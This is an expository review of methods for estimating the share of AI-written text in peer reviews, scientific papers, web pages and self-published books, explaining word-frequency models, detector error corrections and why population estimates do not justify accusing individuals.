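Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, used the same model on later reviews and reported that 26.65% of ICLR 2025 reviews showed substantial AI modification, almost double the year before. This figure isn't comparable with the 10.6% because they estimated α for each review and counted those above 15%, so theirs is a share of reviews. An average review has about 26 sentences, too few for a stable estimate, and applying a cut-off to single reviews amounts to using a detector with its own false-positive rate. They also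 took their reference words from computer-science abstracts and AI paraphrases of them, which differ in style from reviews. A conventional detector scan classed over 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as AI-generated, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026).

A conference could run the mixture model on its own archive with very little computation, since the calculation consists of counting words. To act against individual reviewers, it would need other evidence, such as reviews that follow instructions hidden in the papers.

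### Counting excess words

The mixture model needs a sample of AI writing, and researchers who produce one have to guess which models people used and what they asked for. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) avoids this guess by comparing each word's frequency with its frequency in earlier years. The idea comes from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years.

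They analyzed 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. For each word, they drew a line through its frequency in 2021 and 2022 and extended it to 2024. The word "potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than the line predicted. If the trend would otherwise have continued, AI must have worked on at least 5.2% of abstracts, because the surplus abstracts would not have contained the word without it. The figure is a lower bound because it excludes abstracts that AI processed without adding "potential".

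Combining words raises the lower bound. A set of 291 rarer words, such as "delves", gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a set of ten common ones, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. The researchers averaged the two and concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, or about 200,000 papers a year.

The same formula lies behind both methods. The excess-word researcher simply doesn't know the AI frequency, but it can't be higher than 100%, so

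α ≥ (observed − human) / (100% − human).

For the word in the earlier example, the bound is (3 − 1) / (100 − 1), or about 2%, while the mixture model gives 18%. The bound is correct but nearly useless because AI uses that word in only 12% of its sentences. It becomes informative when the researcher measures longer texts and a larger set of words, so that almost every AI-processed text contains at least one of them.

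### Scientific papers in 2025 and 2026

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied this approach to the full text of 1.19 million biomedical papers, drawing on a list of 379 style words that had become unusually common by 2024. The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts from December 2025, while the 2018–2022 trend predicted 33%. The 17-point gap gives a bound of 17%, which the formula above raises to 17/67, or 25%. The researchers tried many sets of words and kept the one that gave the highest statistically stable bound. Since nearly all papers contained a word from that set, they treated the bound as an estimate of the true share.

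The share of papers with AI use somewhere in the text was 89% in December 2025 and 77% for the whole year. A single paragraph polished by AI may be enough for a paper to count. For passages of equal length, the December share was 68% in Discussion sections and 32% in Methods sections.

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists…*, applied Liang's mixture model to more than two million papers from the same archive to estimate the share of sentences written by AI. Between 2021 and 2024, that share rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking ones. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 52% of full papers in 2024 had some AI involvement. Both results can be right, because half of all papers could contain some AI text while AI wrote fewer than a fifth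 of all sentences. But Liu's 2021 estimates predate ChatGPT and should be close to zero, so the later ones are probably a few points too high as well.

Holzwarth and colleagues checked their method on simulated data and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But the simulation supplied the correct human frequencies, so it tested the arithmetic but not the extrapolated trend. The estimate depends heavily on that trend when people already used the marker words often. In 2025, 95% of British papers contained a marker word, and the estimated AI share was 28%, which implies that about 93% would have contained one without AI. If the expected figure were 94%, the estimate would fall to about 17%, and at 92% it would rise to about 38%. The estimate for South Korea, 85%, is less sensitive because only 72% of Korean papers contained a marker word in 2022.

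The choice of estimator can matter even more. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, made three estimates for Korean-language abstracts published from January to August 2026. One verb, meaning "suggest", appeared in 21.4% of them against an expected 5.3%, which gives a lower bound of 16.1%. A set of marker words gave a lower bound of 33.0%, and Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator gave 72.1%. The lower bounds are consistent with the highest estimate, but a journal editor's view of the problem would depend heavily on which of the three they saw.

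### Outdated reference texts

The mixture model's estimate is accurate only if its sample of AI writing resembles the AI text being measured. If current models used the word in the first example in 6% of sentences rather than 12%, the AI share would be 40% instead of 18%. The table above shows an error in the other direction. An estimator built on GPT-3.5 reviews gave 14.7% when the true share of GPT-4 text was 10%, presumably because GPT-4 used the telltale adjectives even more. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two mixture studies of computer-science abstracts from early 2024 that used different prompts and models and estimated AI shares of 35% and 18%.

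An analyst can detect the problem by generating text with a newer model, mixing it with old human text and checking whether the estimate matches the known share. The analyst can then correct it by rebuilding the reference with the models people use and reporting a range across several prompts. Lee generated 1,437 abstracts with models from three providers under 16 prompt conditions. If authors used AI in the way Lee's drafting prompts describe, the 2026 share would be between 77% and 97%. Under other assumptions, the range was wider.

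### People who write like AI, and AI users who hide it

People who read a lot of AI prose may start to write like it, which raises the human frequency of AI-favoured words and makes estimates too high. In the one-word example, if the human frequency had risen from 1% to 2%, the true share would be 10% rather than 18%. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate this effect from direct use, and they note early evidence that AI-favoured words are entering speech. They and Holzwarth and colleagues expect the effect to be smaller and slower than that of AI editing, but that assumption becomes less safe the longer people use chatbots.

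People who imitate AI style should pick up its words one at a time, whereas a model tends to put several of its characteristic words into the same text. Kousha and Thelwall, in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), found that the correlation between "underscore" and "delve" within papers rose from 0.018 in 2022 to 0.311 in 2024. Lee found that in 2026 a plain Korean verb for examining something appeared in 7.3% of abstracts that contained a rising marker word, compared with 12.7% of the others. Both findings favour direct AI use over imitation, although an author who had absorbed the entire style would produce the same patterns.

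Marker words can also become less common while AI use continues. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked 1.29 million preprint abstracts and found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in April 2024, just after researchers had publicised them as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant", which had attracted less notice, kept rising. When Geng and Trotta told a model to avoid four such words, it used them less but did not stop entirely. Someone who tracked only "delve" would have concluded that scientists were using AI less.

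The sign to look for is therefore a fall in well-known markers while obscure ones keep rising. Geng and Trotta recommend measuring common words, including ones that AI uses less than people do, such as "is" and "are", because authors rarely think to adjust them. Another option is to choose new markers each year. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) did this for engineering abstracts. Its common markers included "employ" and "utilize" for 2024 and "offer" and "insight" for 2025, and it estimated AI influence at 15.3% in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025.

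Anyone who searches thousands of words for fresh markers will find some that became more common by chance. Lee guarded against this by selecting words in one half of the journals and measuring them in the other. Lee also ran the procedure on placebo years before ChatGPT, when the true excess was zero. The false excess was at most 2.9 points, compared with the 33.0 points for 2026.

### Light editing

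Many writers use AI only to correct their grammar, and an estimate that counted their work as generated would be misleading. To test whether theirs did, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT proofread old human reviews. The estimated AI share of ICLR 2023 reviews rose only from 1.5% to 2.2%, so proofreading can't account for an estimate of 10.6%. The expanded outlines in the table, by contrast, were counted almost entirely as AI text. Because the estimate measures only wording, it can't distinguish a reviewer who reads the paper, notes five objections and has a chatbot write them up from one who has a chatbot write the review without opening the paper.

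Light editing affects excess-word estimates more, because a single added marker word can cause a whole paper to be counted. One sign of this is that the estimate rises with the length of the text. Holzwarth and colleagues found AI involvement in 54% of complete Methods sections but in only 32% of 255-word passages from them, which suggests that authors had used AI on parts of the section. Analysts therefore compare passages of equal length or, like Liu and colleagues, estimate the share of sentences written or edited with AI.

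### Changes in topic and style

Events unrelated to AI also change vocabulary. In 2021, four words connected with Covid-19 produced an excess of 6.9 points in biomedical abstracts. Such shifts consist mainly of nouns tied to a subject, whereas Kobak and colleagues found that the 2024 excess came almost entirely from style words, two-thirds of them verbs. Analysts therefore sort the words by hand and discard those tied to a subject. This sorting can change the estimate considerably. When Lee kept only the words that three AI annotators all classed as style, the bound for 2026 fell from 33.0% to 14.7%. But comparing each abstract with the most similar earlier one from the same journal gave a bound of 34.1%, so a change in research topics is unlikely to explain most of the rise.

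Writing style also changes over time, even when the subject stays the same. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a human–computer interaction conference, found that most measures of style were already changing before AI models became available. For example, passive voice had almost halved since the 1980s, and authors referred to themselves twice as often. In a simulation, *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) showed that detectors trained on human text from 2010 increasingly mistook human writing for AI as the decade went on. A researcher who compares 2026 with a single earlier year will count some of this change as AI use.

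The usual defence is to extend a trend instead of assuming a constant level, and to check it against ordinary words that AI doesn't favour. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) found 89,617 abstracts from 2024 containing such control words, compared with 87,318 projected from earlier growth, a difference of less than 3%. Extrapolation becomes less reliable with distance, though. Lee's placebo tests reached at most four years past the last year of data, the distance from 2022 to 2026, so that corpus offers no equivalent check for an estimate of AI use in 2027.

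## Correcting a detector's errors: the ICLR 2026 reviews and the open web

Unlike a word count, a detector gives a verdict on every text. A researcher who knows how often those verdicts are wrong can still recover the share by rearranging the equation in the first section:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method, now called the Rogan–Gladen correction, in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator is the observed flag rate minus the false positive rate, which is the flag rate the detector would produce if nobody had used AI. The denominator is the sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which is how much the flag rate would rise if the true share of AI use went from 0% to 100%.

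Suppose a detector catches 72.5% of AI text and flags 30% of a set of web pages. If it wrongly flags 4.5% of human pages, the prevalence of AI text is (30 − 4.5) / (72.5 − 4.5), or 37.5%. If it wrongly flags 28.5% of them, the prevalence is (30 − 28.5) / (72.5 − 28.5), or about 3.4%. The detection rate and both false-positive rates are for one detector in the October 2026 study of the open web by Visokay and colleagues. The lower false-positive rate applies to pages entirely in English and the higher one to pages that combine English with another language. We therefore can't tell from the 30% flag rate alone whether AI was used on more than a third of the pages or only about 3%.

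The correction can also magnify mistakes in its inputs. An error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate moves the estimate by about 0.9 points at the lower rate and about 2.2 points at the higher one. A flag rate below the false-positive rate gives a negative prevalence, which suggests that the true share is near zero or that the false-positive rate is wrong. If the sensitivity is no higher than the false-positive rate, the detector can't distinguish AI text from human text, and no correction will help.

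### Negative controls

The open-web study shows why a detector needs testing on the kind of text it will be used on. Visokay and colleagues set an open detector made by Pangram to wrongly flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark, then ran it on archived web pages from before 2022. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. Among English-only pages, the rate ranged from 2.2% on .edu sites to 5.2% on .com sites. The false positives clustered within particular websites, so the detector was probably reacting to page templates rather than the prose. Binoculars, a detector with a different design, flagged only 2.8% of the same bilingual pages.

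A control is useful only if it contains almost no AI text. Some people were already publishing text from earlier models such as GPT-3 in 2021, so the researchers also ran Pangram's commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open detector had flagged. If those 1,593 pages had contained much AI text, the stronger detector would have found some of it.

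Negative controls measure only false positives. To measure sensitivity, a researcher needs text known to be written by AI and has to assume that it resembles the AI text in the target. So the estimates below usually have better evidence about false positives than about missed AI text.

### Pangram's scan of the ICLR 2026 reviews

Pangram produced the best-known count of AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026, which the conference did not commission. The company was responding to a public bounty from Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who offered it after authors complained about reviews that seemed to come from a chatbot. Pangram did not need ICLR's permission because the reviews are public.

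Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that Pangram classed 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. Emi rounds the total to 70,000, but 15,899 would then be nearly 23%. More than half of the reviews showed some AI involvement. Pangram used a version of EditLens with five levels: fully human, lightly edited, moderately edited, heavily edited and fully AI-generated.

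As a negative control, the company ran EditLens on the ICLR 2022 reviews. It wrongly classed about one human review in 1,000 as lightly edited, one in 5,000 as moderately edited and one in 10,000 as heavily edited. It classed none as fully AI-generated. With error rates this low, the Rogan–Gladen formula's correction for false positives barely changes the 21%. Its correction for missed AI use could change the figure more, but Emi reports no sensitivity for reviews. A sensitivity of 90% would raise the share to about 23%, and 75% would raise it to 28%. If the 21% is wrong, it is therefore probably too low.

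That conclusion depends on the control. Emi acknowledges that some older conference papers were in Pangram's training data but does not say whether the 2022 reviews were. If they were, the control would make the detector look better than it is. The low error rates also apply only to ICLR reviews, and another version of EditLens did much worse on the pre-ChatGPT LinkedIn posts that Wu and colleagues scored. Pangram, which sells the detector, benefits from a high figure, but it published its results for every review, so anyone can check them.

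Neither share measures misconduct. ICLR's rules require authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model. Reviewers can use one for spelling and grammar, but having it write a whole review may violate the conference's code of ethics, because the reviewer passes off the model's opinion as their own and may breach confidentiality. Most of the reviews with some AI editing could therefore have been legitimate. Emi does not report how many reviewers disclosed their use, so we can't tell from the scan how much of it was undisclosed.

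ICLR responded with a policy update, which the blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* summarises. Area chairs, the researchers who oversee the reviewing, would examine problematic reviews, and authors could report bad ones confidentially. A reviewer who made false claims or used AI carelessly could have their own papers rejected without review. For suspect papers, the conference would use detectors only to choose which ones people should examine. These measures all deal with individual cases, and none in the summary involves estimating how common AI use is, even though the conference holds the reviews and the disclosures. The post also notes that Pangram's detector missed some reviews with obvious signs of AI authorship, which fits the suspicion that 21% is too low.

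### What the corrected academic estimates add

Before this scan, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had tried to count AI-written reviews at ICLR in *The AI Review Lottery*. They ran GPTZero on the 28,028 reviews from the 2024 conference, and it flagged 4,887, or 17.4%. They also ran it on the reviews from 2018 to 2023, where it flagged between 0.9% and 2.0% a year, and settled on a false-positive rate of 1.7%. After subtracting that rate, they estimated that at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews had AI assistance. GPTZero's technical chief told them the company had not trained its detector on the old reviews. Such training could have biased the control.

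They call the result a lower bound because they subtracted false positives but did not divide by GPTZero's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. If GPTZero caught 80% of the AI-assisted reviews, the full correction would raise the estimate to about 20%. The choice of threshold changes the estimate more. They counted a review as AI-assisted if GPTZero put the probability of human authorship below 50%. Lowering that cut-off to 5% reduced the estimate to just over 7%.

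The 15.8% for 2024 is not comparable with the 21% for 2026, because GPTZero's 2024 count included reviews that mixed human and AI writing, while the 2026 figure covers only fully generated ones. Under GPTZero's definition, the 2026 share must lie between 21% and Pangram's share for any AI involvement, which was over half. AI use therefore probably grew much faster than a rise from 15.8% to 21% suggests.

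The share of submissions with a flagged review is higher than the share of reviews flagged, because each paper had almost four reviewers. In 2024, 49.4% of submissions received at least one flagged review. With a false-positive rate of 1.7%, about 6% would have received one even if no reviewer had used AI. The researchers also found that AI-assisted reviews gave slightly higher scores than human reviews of the same paper, and that borderline papers with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted. A conference therefore has a reason to know the share of AI-assisted reviews even if it never penalises a reviewer.

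Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used the full Rogan–Gladen correction to examine a decision by arXiv, a large free archive of research papers. On October 31, 2025, arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, saying that AI-generated ones had become common, but it gave no figures. Elazar and Antoniak estimated the AI share of such papers and of ordinary research papers, mainly from titles and abstracts. They used the word-frequency model from Liang and colleagues and, separately, Pangram's detector.

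The control was computer-science papers from 2020 to 2022. Pangram flagged none of them, but the word-frequency model estimated an AI share of 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for the rest. Review papers apparently used the adjectives the model treats as signs of AI before chatbots were common. Correcting each group with its own false-positive rate gave AI shares of 21.4% for review papers and 14.0% for the others over 2023 to 2025. If the word-frequency model had missed no AI text, the uncorrected figures would have been about 32% and 16%, so the correction removed more than half of the gap between the groups. Using a single false-positive rate for all papers would have left much of that gap in place.

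The two methods still disagreed after the correction. For review papers in 2025, the corrected word-frequency estimate was 28.2% and Pangram's flag rate was 43.3%. Both methods found a higher share of AI-written papers among reviews than among research papers, so arXiv was right on that point. But research papers are so much more numerous that arXiv received almost six times as many AI-written research papers as AI-written reviews. If arXiv had counted them before adopting its rule, it would have known that the rule left most AI-written papers untouched.

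### About a quarter of the open web

Visokay and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the web as a whole. They sampled pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web roughly once a month. They used 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026 and scored 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 websites. They included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which excluded 42% of archived pages.

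To include enough prominent websites, the researchers divided sites into six strata by PageRank, a score that estimates how much time someone following links at random would spend on each site. From each snapshot they took all of the roughly 900 sites in the top stratum, which include WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and random samples of sites from the other five, the lowest of which consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. They then picked pages at random within each selected site.

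Two detectors, the open Pangram model and Binoculars, scored the English pages. The Pangram model was trained on labelled examples of human and AI text. Binoculars needs no such training. It compares how surprising a text is to one language model with how surprising a second model's predictions are to the first. The researchers chose detectors with different designs, hoping they would make different mistakes. Only the Pangram model scored the non-English pages, because Binoculars detected just 15% of the AI text in other languages.

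The 30 snapshots from before 2022 served as negative controls, and benchmarks of known AI text provided the sensitivities. The researchers used a Bayesian model instead of applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to each group of pages, because some groups are small and the error rates are themselves uncertain. The model groups pages by language, length, stratum and domain ending, and treats both the AI share in each group and the detectors' error rates as unknown. For each possible set of values, it calculates how many pages the detectors should flag, and it gives more weight to sets that match the actual flags, the controls and the benchmarks. Estimates for small groups also use data from similar groups. The result is a range of plausible AI shares.

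For August 2026, the model estimated that 23.6% of eligible pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true share lies in that interval. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year from then to August 2026.

| Eligible pages, August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
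|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most prominent websites (top stratum) | 11.6% |
| Least prominent websites (bottom stratum) | 27.5% |

Differences in language, length and stratum explain little of this pattern. When the researchers gave each domain type the same mix of all three, the .com share fell only to 26.4%, and the .gov and .edu shares rose to 7.5% and 7.0%. The two lowest strata accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth since December 2021. People who follow links from prominent sites will therefore see a smaller share of AI text than 23.6%.

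### How firm the web estimate is

Nobody can certify that a large set of ordinary web pages from after 2022 was written by humans, so a rise in flags could mean either that more pages contain AI text or that the detector is misjudging more human pages. To separate the two explanations, the researchers assumed that the detectors' error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. Across 15 versions of the model that kept this assumption and a time trend, the August 2026 estimate ranged from 22.3% to 24.2%. A version with no change in error rates gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a pilot on part of the data, the researchers instead allowed the false-positive rate to drift gradually. The estimate for the final months then ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed, and they could not tell from the data which assumption was better.

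The published interval therefore understates the uncertainty in the web estimate. The steep rise is hard to dispute, as is the ordering of domain types, which was the same in all 15 versions. The 24% figure is less certain. The model's estimate for December 2021 is also about 1.9%, when the true share was presumably close to zero, so some false positives probably remain in the estimate.

The estimate depends mostly on one detector, the Pangram model. The second, Binoculars, contributed less than the design suggests. It caught between 34% and 73% of the AI text in the benchmarks, but in the latest snapshots it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that the Pangram model flagged. In the fitted model, it is little better than chance on many pages.

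The non-English figure is the weakest. The open Pangram model caught only 36.3% of the AI text in the multilingual benchmark, so each flagged page has to represent almost three AI pages. Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the same texts, which shows that the low rate was due to the open detector. The benchmark covers eight languages besides English, its AI text comes from 2023 models, and more than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages that no validation set included. If the detector had no false positives and flagged 6% of pages, a sensitivity of 36.3% would imply a prevalence of about 17%, while 70.8% would imply 8%. The study's own estimates for these pages ranged from 13.3% to 18.4%, depending on the model version. English pages probably contain more AI text than non-English pages, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

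Comparisons between countries have the same problem. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran Pangram's commercial detector on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. It flagged almost nothing in 2021, but by 2026 it flagged on average 7% of the text in Chinese documents and 5% in American ones. The 2021 baseline is a good control for false positives, but it doesn't show how much AI text the detector misses in Chinese, and Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that independent tests of its Chinese performance are scarce. A modest difference in sensitivity between the two languages could mean that the true gap between the countries is wider or reversed.

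### Why Pew found 10% and Graphite 50%

Two other 2026 studies used Common Crawl and reached very different figures. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center study that Fortune described, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages from July 2026. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of new English articles.

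| | Visokay and colleagues | Bestvater and colleagues | Graphite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | Any language, at least 500 characters of main text | English pages | English articles and list articles of at least 100 words |
| Period | Everything online in August 2026 | Everything online in July 2026 | Published January to March 2026 |
| Detectors | Open Pangram, Binoculars | Open Pangram | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, averaged |
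| What counts | Any page the model judges AI-generated or AI-edited | Score of 0.2 or more out of 1 | Mostly AI-written |
| Correction | False positives and misses | None | None, though Graphite measured both |
| Share | 23.6% (32.8% of English-only pages) | 10% | 49.9% |

The gap between the 10% and the 32.8% for English-only pages is surprising because both studies used the same open Pangram model. Part of the explanation is the text each study gave the model. Bestvater and colleagues scored the whole body text of each page, which can include menus and other boilerplate, while Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped pages that had too little of it. Visokay and colleagues calculate that without this step their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages. They describe that range as consistent with Pew's result, although 10% lies below it.

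The threshold probably explains some of the rest. Pew Research Center says in its methodology that it chose the cut-off of 0.2 to match the results of Pangram's commercial detector. About 1% of pages from before ChatGPT exceeded it, compared with 4.5% in the other study, so Pew's setting appears stricter. A stricter setting misses more AI text, and Pew did not correct for misses. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 72.5%, the Rogan–Gladen formula would raise the 10% to 12.6%. The true sensitivity at Pew's cut-off is probably lower, which would raise the estimate further.

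Pew's higher figure of 35%, for pages published since ChatGPT's release, covers only pages that carry a date. Only 10% to 15% of pages do, and they are not a random subset, so the figure can't be generalized to all new pages.

Graphite's figure is higher mainly because it covers only articles from a single recent quarter. The agency sampled about 55,400 articles published since January 2020 and classified each with three detectors. To measure false positives, it ran the detectors on 15,700 articles dated before ChatGPT's release, and they flagged between 1.4% and 1.8%. To measure misses, it had three recent models write 2,000 articles each from short summaries of real ones. On average, the detectors missed between 0.07% and 1.97% of these. Putting these rates into the formula lowers the figure from 49.9% to 49.6%.

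The correction is small because Graphite tested its detectors on easy cases, articles that a model wrote in one go and nobody edited. Real publishers edit, and as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out, many articles are no longer purely human or purely AI. Graphite acknowledges that it did not test its detectors on AI drafts that a person had revised. If they caught only 80% of the mostly-AI articles on the web, the share of such articles would be about 62%.

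Graphite's control has another weakness, which may instead inflate the measured false-positive rate. Graphite selected old articles by publication date but took its copies from a recent crawl, and a site can rewrite an article with AI and keep the old date. Some of the false positives may therefore be real AI text. The archived pages that Visokay and colleagues used avoid this problem because each snapshot preserves the page as it was at the time. This may help explain why Pangram's commercial detector flagged 1.8% of Graphite's old articles but only two in 20,100 archived pages, although the detector versions and the kinds of page also differ.

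The two studies also disagree about the trend. Graphite finds that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that growth across the web has accelerated. The overall AI share can keep rising while the share of new articles is flat, because newer pages gradually replace older ones in the archive, but this does not explain the acceleration. AI text may have been spreading from articles to other pages, such as product descriptions and small-business sites. That would fit the finding that growth is concentrated among the least prominent websites, but neither study tests it directly.

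### Which way each error pushes the estimate

Detectors often fail on the same texts. On a large English benchmark, the open Pangram model and Binoculars each missed about 28% of the AI texts. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same text in under 8% of cases, but they did so in about 13%. Assuming independence therefore overstates the evidence from two "human" verdicts and underestimates the AI share. Overlapping false positives would cause the opposite error, but on 1.77 million old English pages the two detectors' false positives overlapped almost exactly as often as chance predicts. Pangram 4 and the open Pangram model share many more of their misses, so Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of the main estimate, because counting both would have made the answer look more certain than it was.

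Pangram's detectors supplied some or all of the flags in the ICLR 2026 scan, the arXiv study, the government study and all three estimates for the web. An error in Pangram's approach would affect all of these studies, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

Tests that overlap with a detector's training data make it look too accurate. The open Pangram model was trained on part of the EditLens benchmark and scored almost perfectly on the rest. Including those results would have raised its measured sensitivity for fully AI-generated English text from 72.5% to 89.9%. In the example at the start of this section, using the higher figure would lower the estimate from 37.5% to about 30%. If the overlap is in the human texts, the false-positive rate looks too low and the corrected estimate comes out too high.

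If a detector misses AI use more often in short texts than in long ones, applying one sensitivity to every length will underestimate AI use in the short texts, and may produce a false trend if lengths change. The proportion of long pages in Common Crawl rose from 49% to 54% over the study period, which would make AI text appear more common even if its share had stayed the same. The study found AI text on 30.2% of long pages and 15.2% of short ones, but it assumed equal sensitivity at every length, so part of that difference may come from that assumption. The effect of length on false positives differs by detector. Binoculars wrongly flagged 6.9% of short pages and 1.3% of long ones, while the Pangram model wrongly flagged a larger share of long pages than short ones.

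Paraphrasing tools rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. This lowers a detector's sensitivity, and a benchmark of unaltered AI text will not show the drop, so prevalence estimates come out too low. If a fifth of the AI pages in the opening example had gone through a tool that always evaded detection, the real sensitivity would be 58% instead of 72.5%, and the prevalence would be about 48% instead of 37.5%. The people who use such tools are likely to be those with the most to hide, so the underestimate will be largest where a host most wants an accurate figure.

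New models have a similar effect when their writing differs from what the detector has learned. Copyleaks missed 0.4% of the articles that Graphite generated with GPT-5 but 4.9% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. If publishers switch to models whose text detectors often miss, the flag rate can level off while AI use keeps growing. Graphite's plateau could have arisen this way, though Copyleaks' low miss rates on all three models make this less likely for unedited text. As with outdated reference texts, the remedy is to test again with text from current models. People who pick up phrases from chatbots raise the estimate, as they do with word counts.

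### Why a sound share does not justify an accusation

The first section's distinction between estimating a share and identifying AI texts is clearest on the bilingual web pages. The study estimates that 20.2% of these pages contain AI text. If the error rates at the start of this section still hold, then among 1,000 such pages the Pangram model would flag about 146 of the 202 AI pages and about 227 of the 798 human ones. About six in ten flags would be wrong, even if the 20.2% estimate were exact. For English-only pages, about one flag in nine would be wrong.

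False positives cluster within websites, so a second flagged page from the same site adds little evidence beyond the first. The same may be true of people, since a detector that misjudges one essay because of its author's style is likely to misjudge that author's next one.

The ICLR scan is a harder case because its error rate is so low. EditLens classed none of the roughly 13,000 reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as one in 4,400, in which case perhaps 14 of the 15,899 flagged reviews from 2026 would be human-written. If the 2022 rate still holds, a flag is strong evidence that AI wrote the text. The strength of that evidence depends on the 2022 control, not on the share of 2026 reviews that were flagged (21%). But a flag can't show whether the objections are the reviewer's own, which is what the conference's rules are mainly about.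 An area chair can investigate that by comparing the review with the paper.

Researchers who publish shares tend to warn against using them in this way. Pew's two Pangram detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but most pages are human-written, and agreeing on those is easy. The detectors scored 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Pew cautions against treating the result for one page as definitive. Atkinson and O'Bryan recommend reporting aggregate trends and using a rise in scores only to decide where to look more closely.

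Visokay and colleagues describe what can happen otherwise. In October 2026, days after the Caine Prize for African Writing announced its winner, the organisers put the winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organisers had not reached a conclusion when the study appeared. They could judge how much weight to give the flag by running the same detector on stories submitted before 2022, though the author's drafts and notes would probably be stronger evidence.

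## Comparing rival estimates: AI-written books on Amazon

Since September 2023, Amazon has asked self-publishing authors whether their books contain AI-generated content, but it doesn't publish a count of the answers, so outsiders have to scan the books. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found AI text in more than 60% of new ebooks by late 2025. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, found substantial AI text in 20% of self-published novels. Originality.ai, a detector company, reported 77% for one self-help subcategory. All three estimates could be roughly right, because they cover different books and use different methods.

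### What each study counted

The economists Reimers and Waldfogel wanted to know whether AI had produced more books worth buying. They used Amazon's search page to count the English-language ebooks released each month from 2020 to 2025 in all 30 categories, and drew 160 titles at random from each category and month. They ran Pangram's detector on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of these titles and weighted the results by the number of releases. They counted a book as AI unless Pangram classed its preview as fully human. About 5% of the previews were partly AI, so a stricter rule would have lowered the AI shares by only a few percentage points.

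Chakrabarty and colleagues studied how AI books affect other authors' sales, a question courts are considering in copyright cases. One of the five biggest publishers supplied daily Amazon sales records, and the publishing industry has an interest in the answer. The researchers drew 15,000 genre novels at random, matching the mix of genres among new releases, and kept the 14,419 with usable sales data. They chose the titles without looking at the text, so the AI-detection results could not influence the selection. They then ran the detector Pangram on each novel, passage by passage. The researchers call a book's AI text "substantial" if Pangram flagged more than 25% of the passages and "light" if it flagged some, but 25% or less.

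Originality.ai scanned the sample pages, descriptions and author biographies of 844 paperbacks in Amazon's "Success" subcategory, according to PPC Land. It found likely AI writing in at least one of the three places for 90% of the books.

| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | New English-language ebooks in all categories | Self-published genre novels with some sales | "Success" paperbacks averaging at least four stars |
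| Published | 2020 to 2025 | January 2023 to March 2026 | August 31 to November 28, 2025 |
| Text examined | 1,000-word preview | Full text | Sample pages |
| What counts | Anything not fully human | Over 25% of passages flagged | "Likely AI" |
| Detector | Pangram | Pangram 3.3 | Originality.ai Lite 1.0.2 |
| Error correction | None, but 9,923 books from 2020 to 2022 serve as a control | None | None reported |
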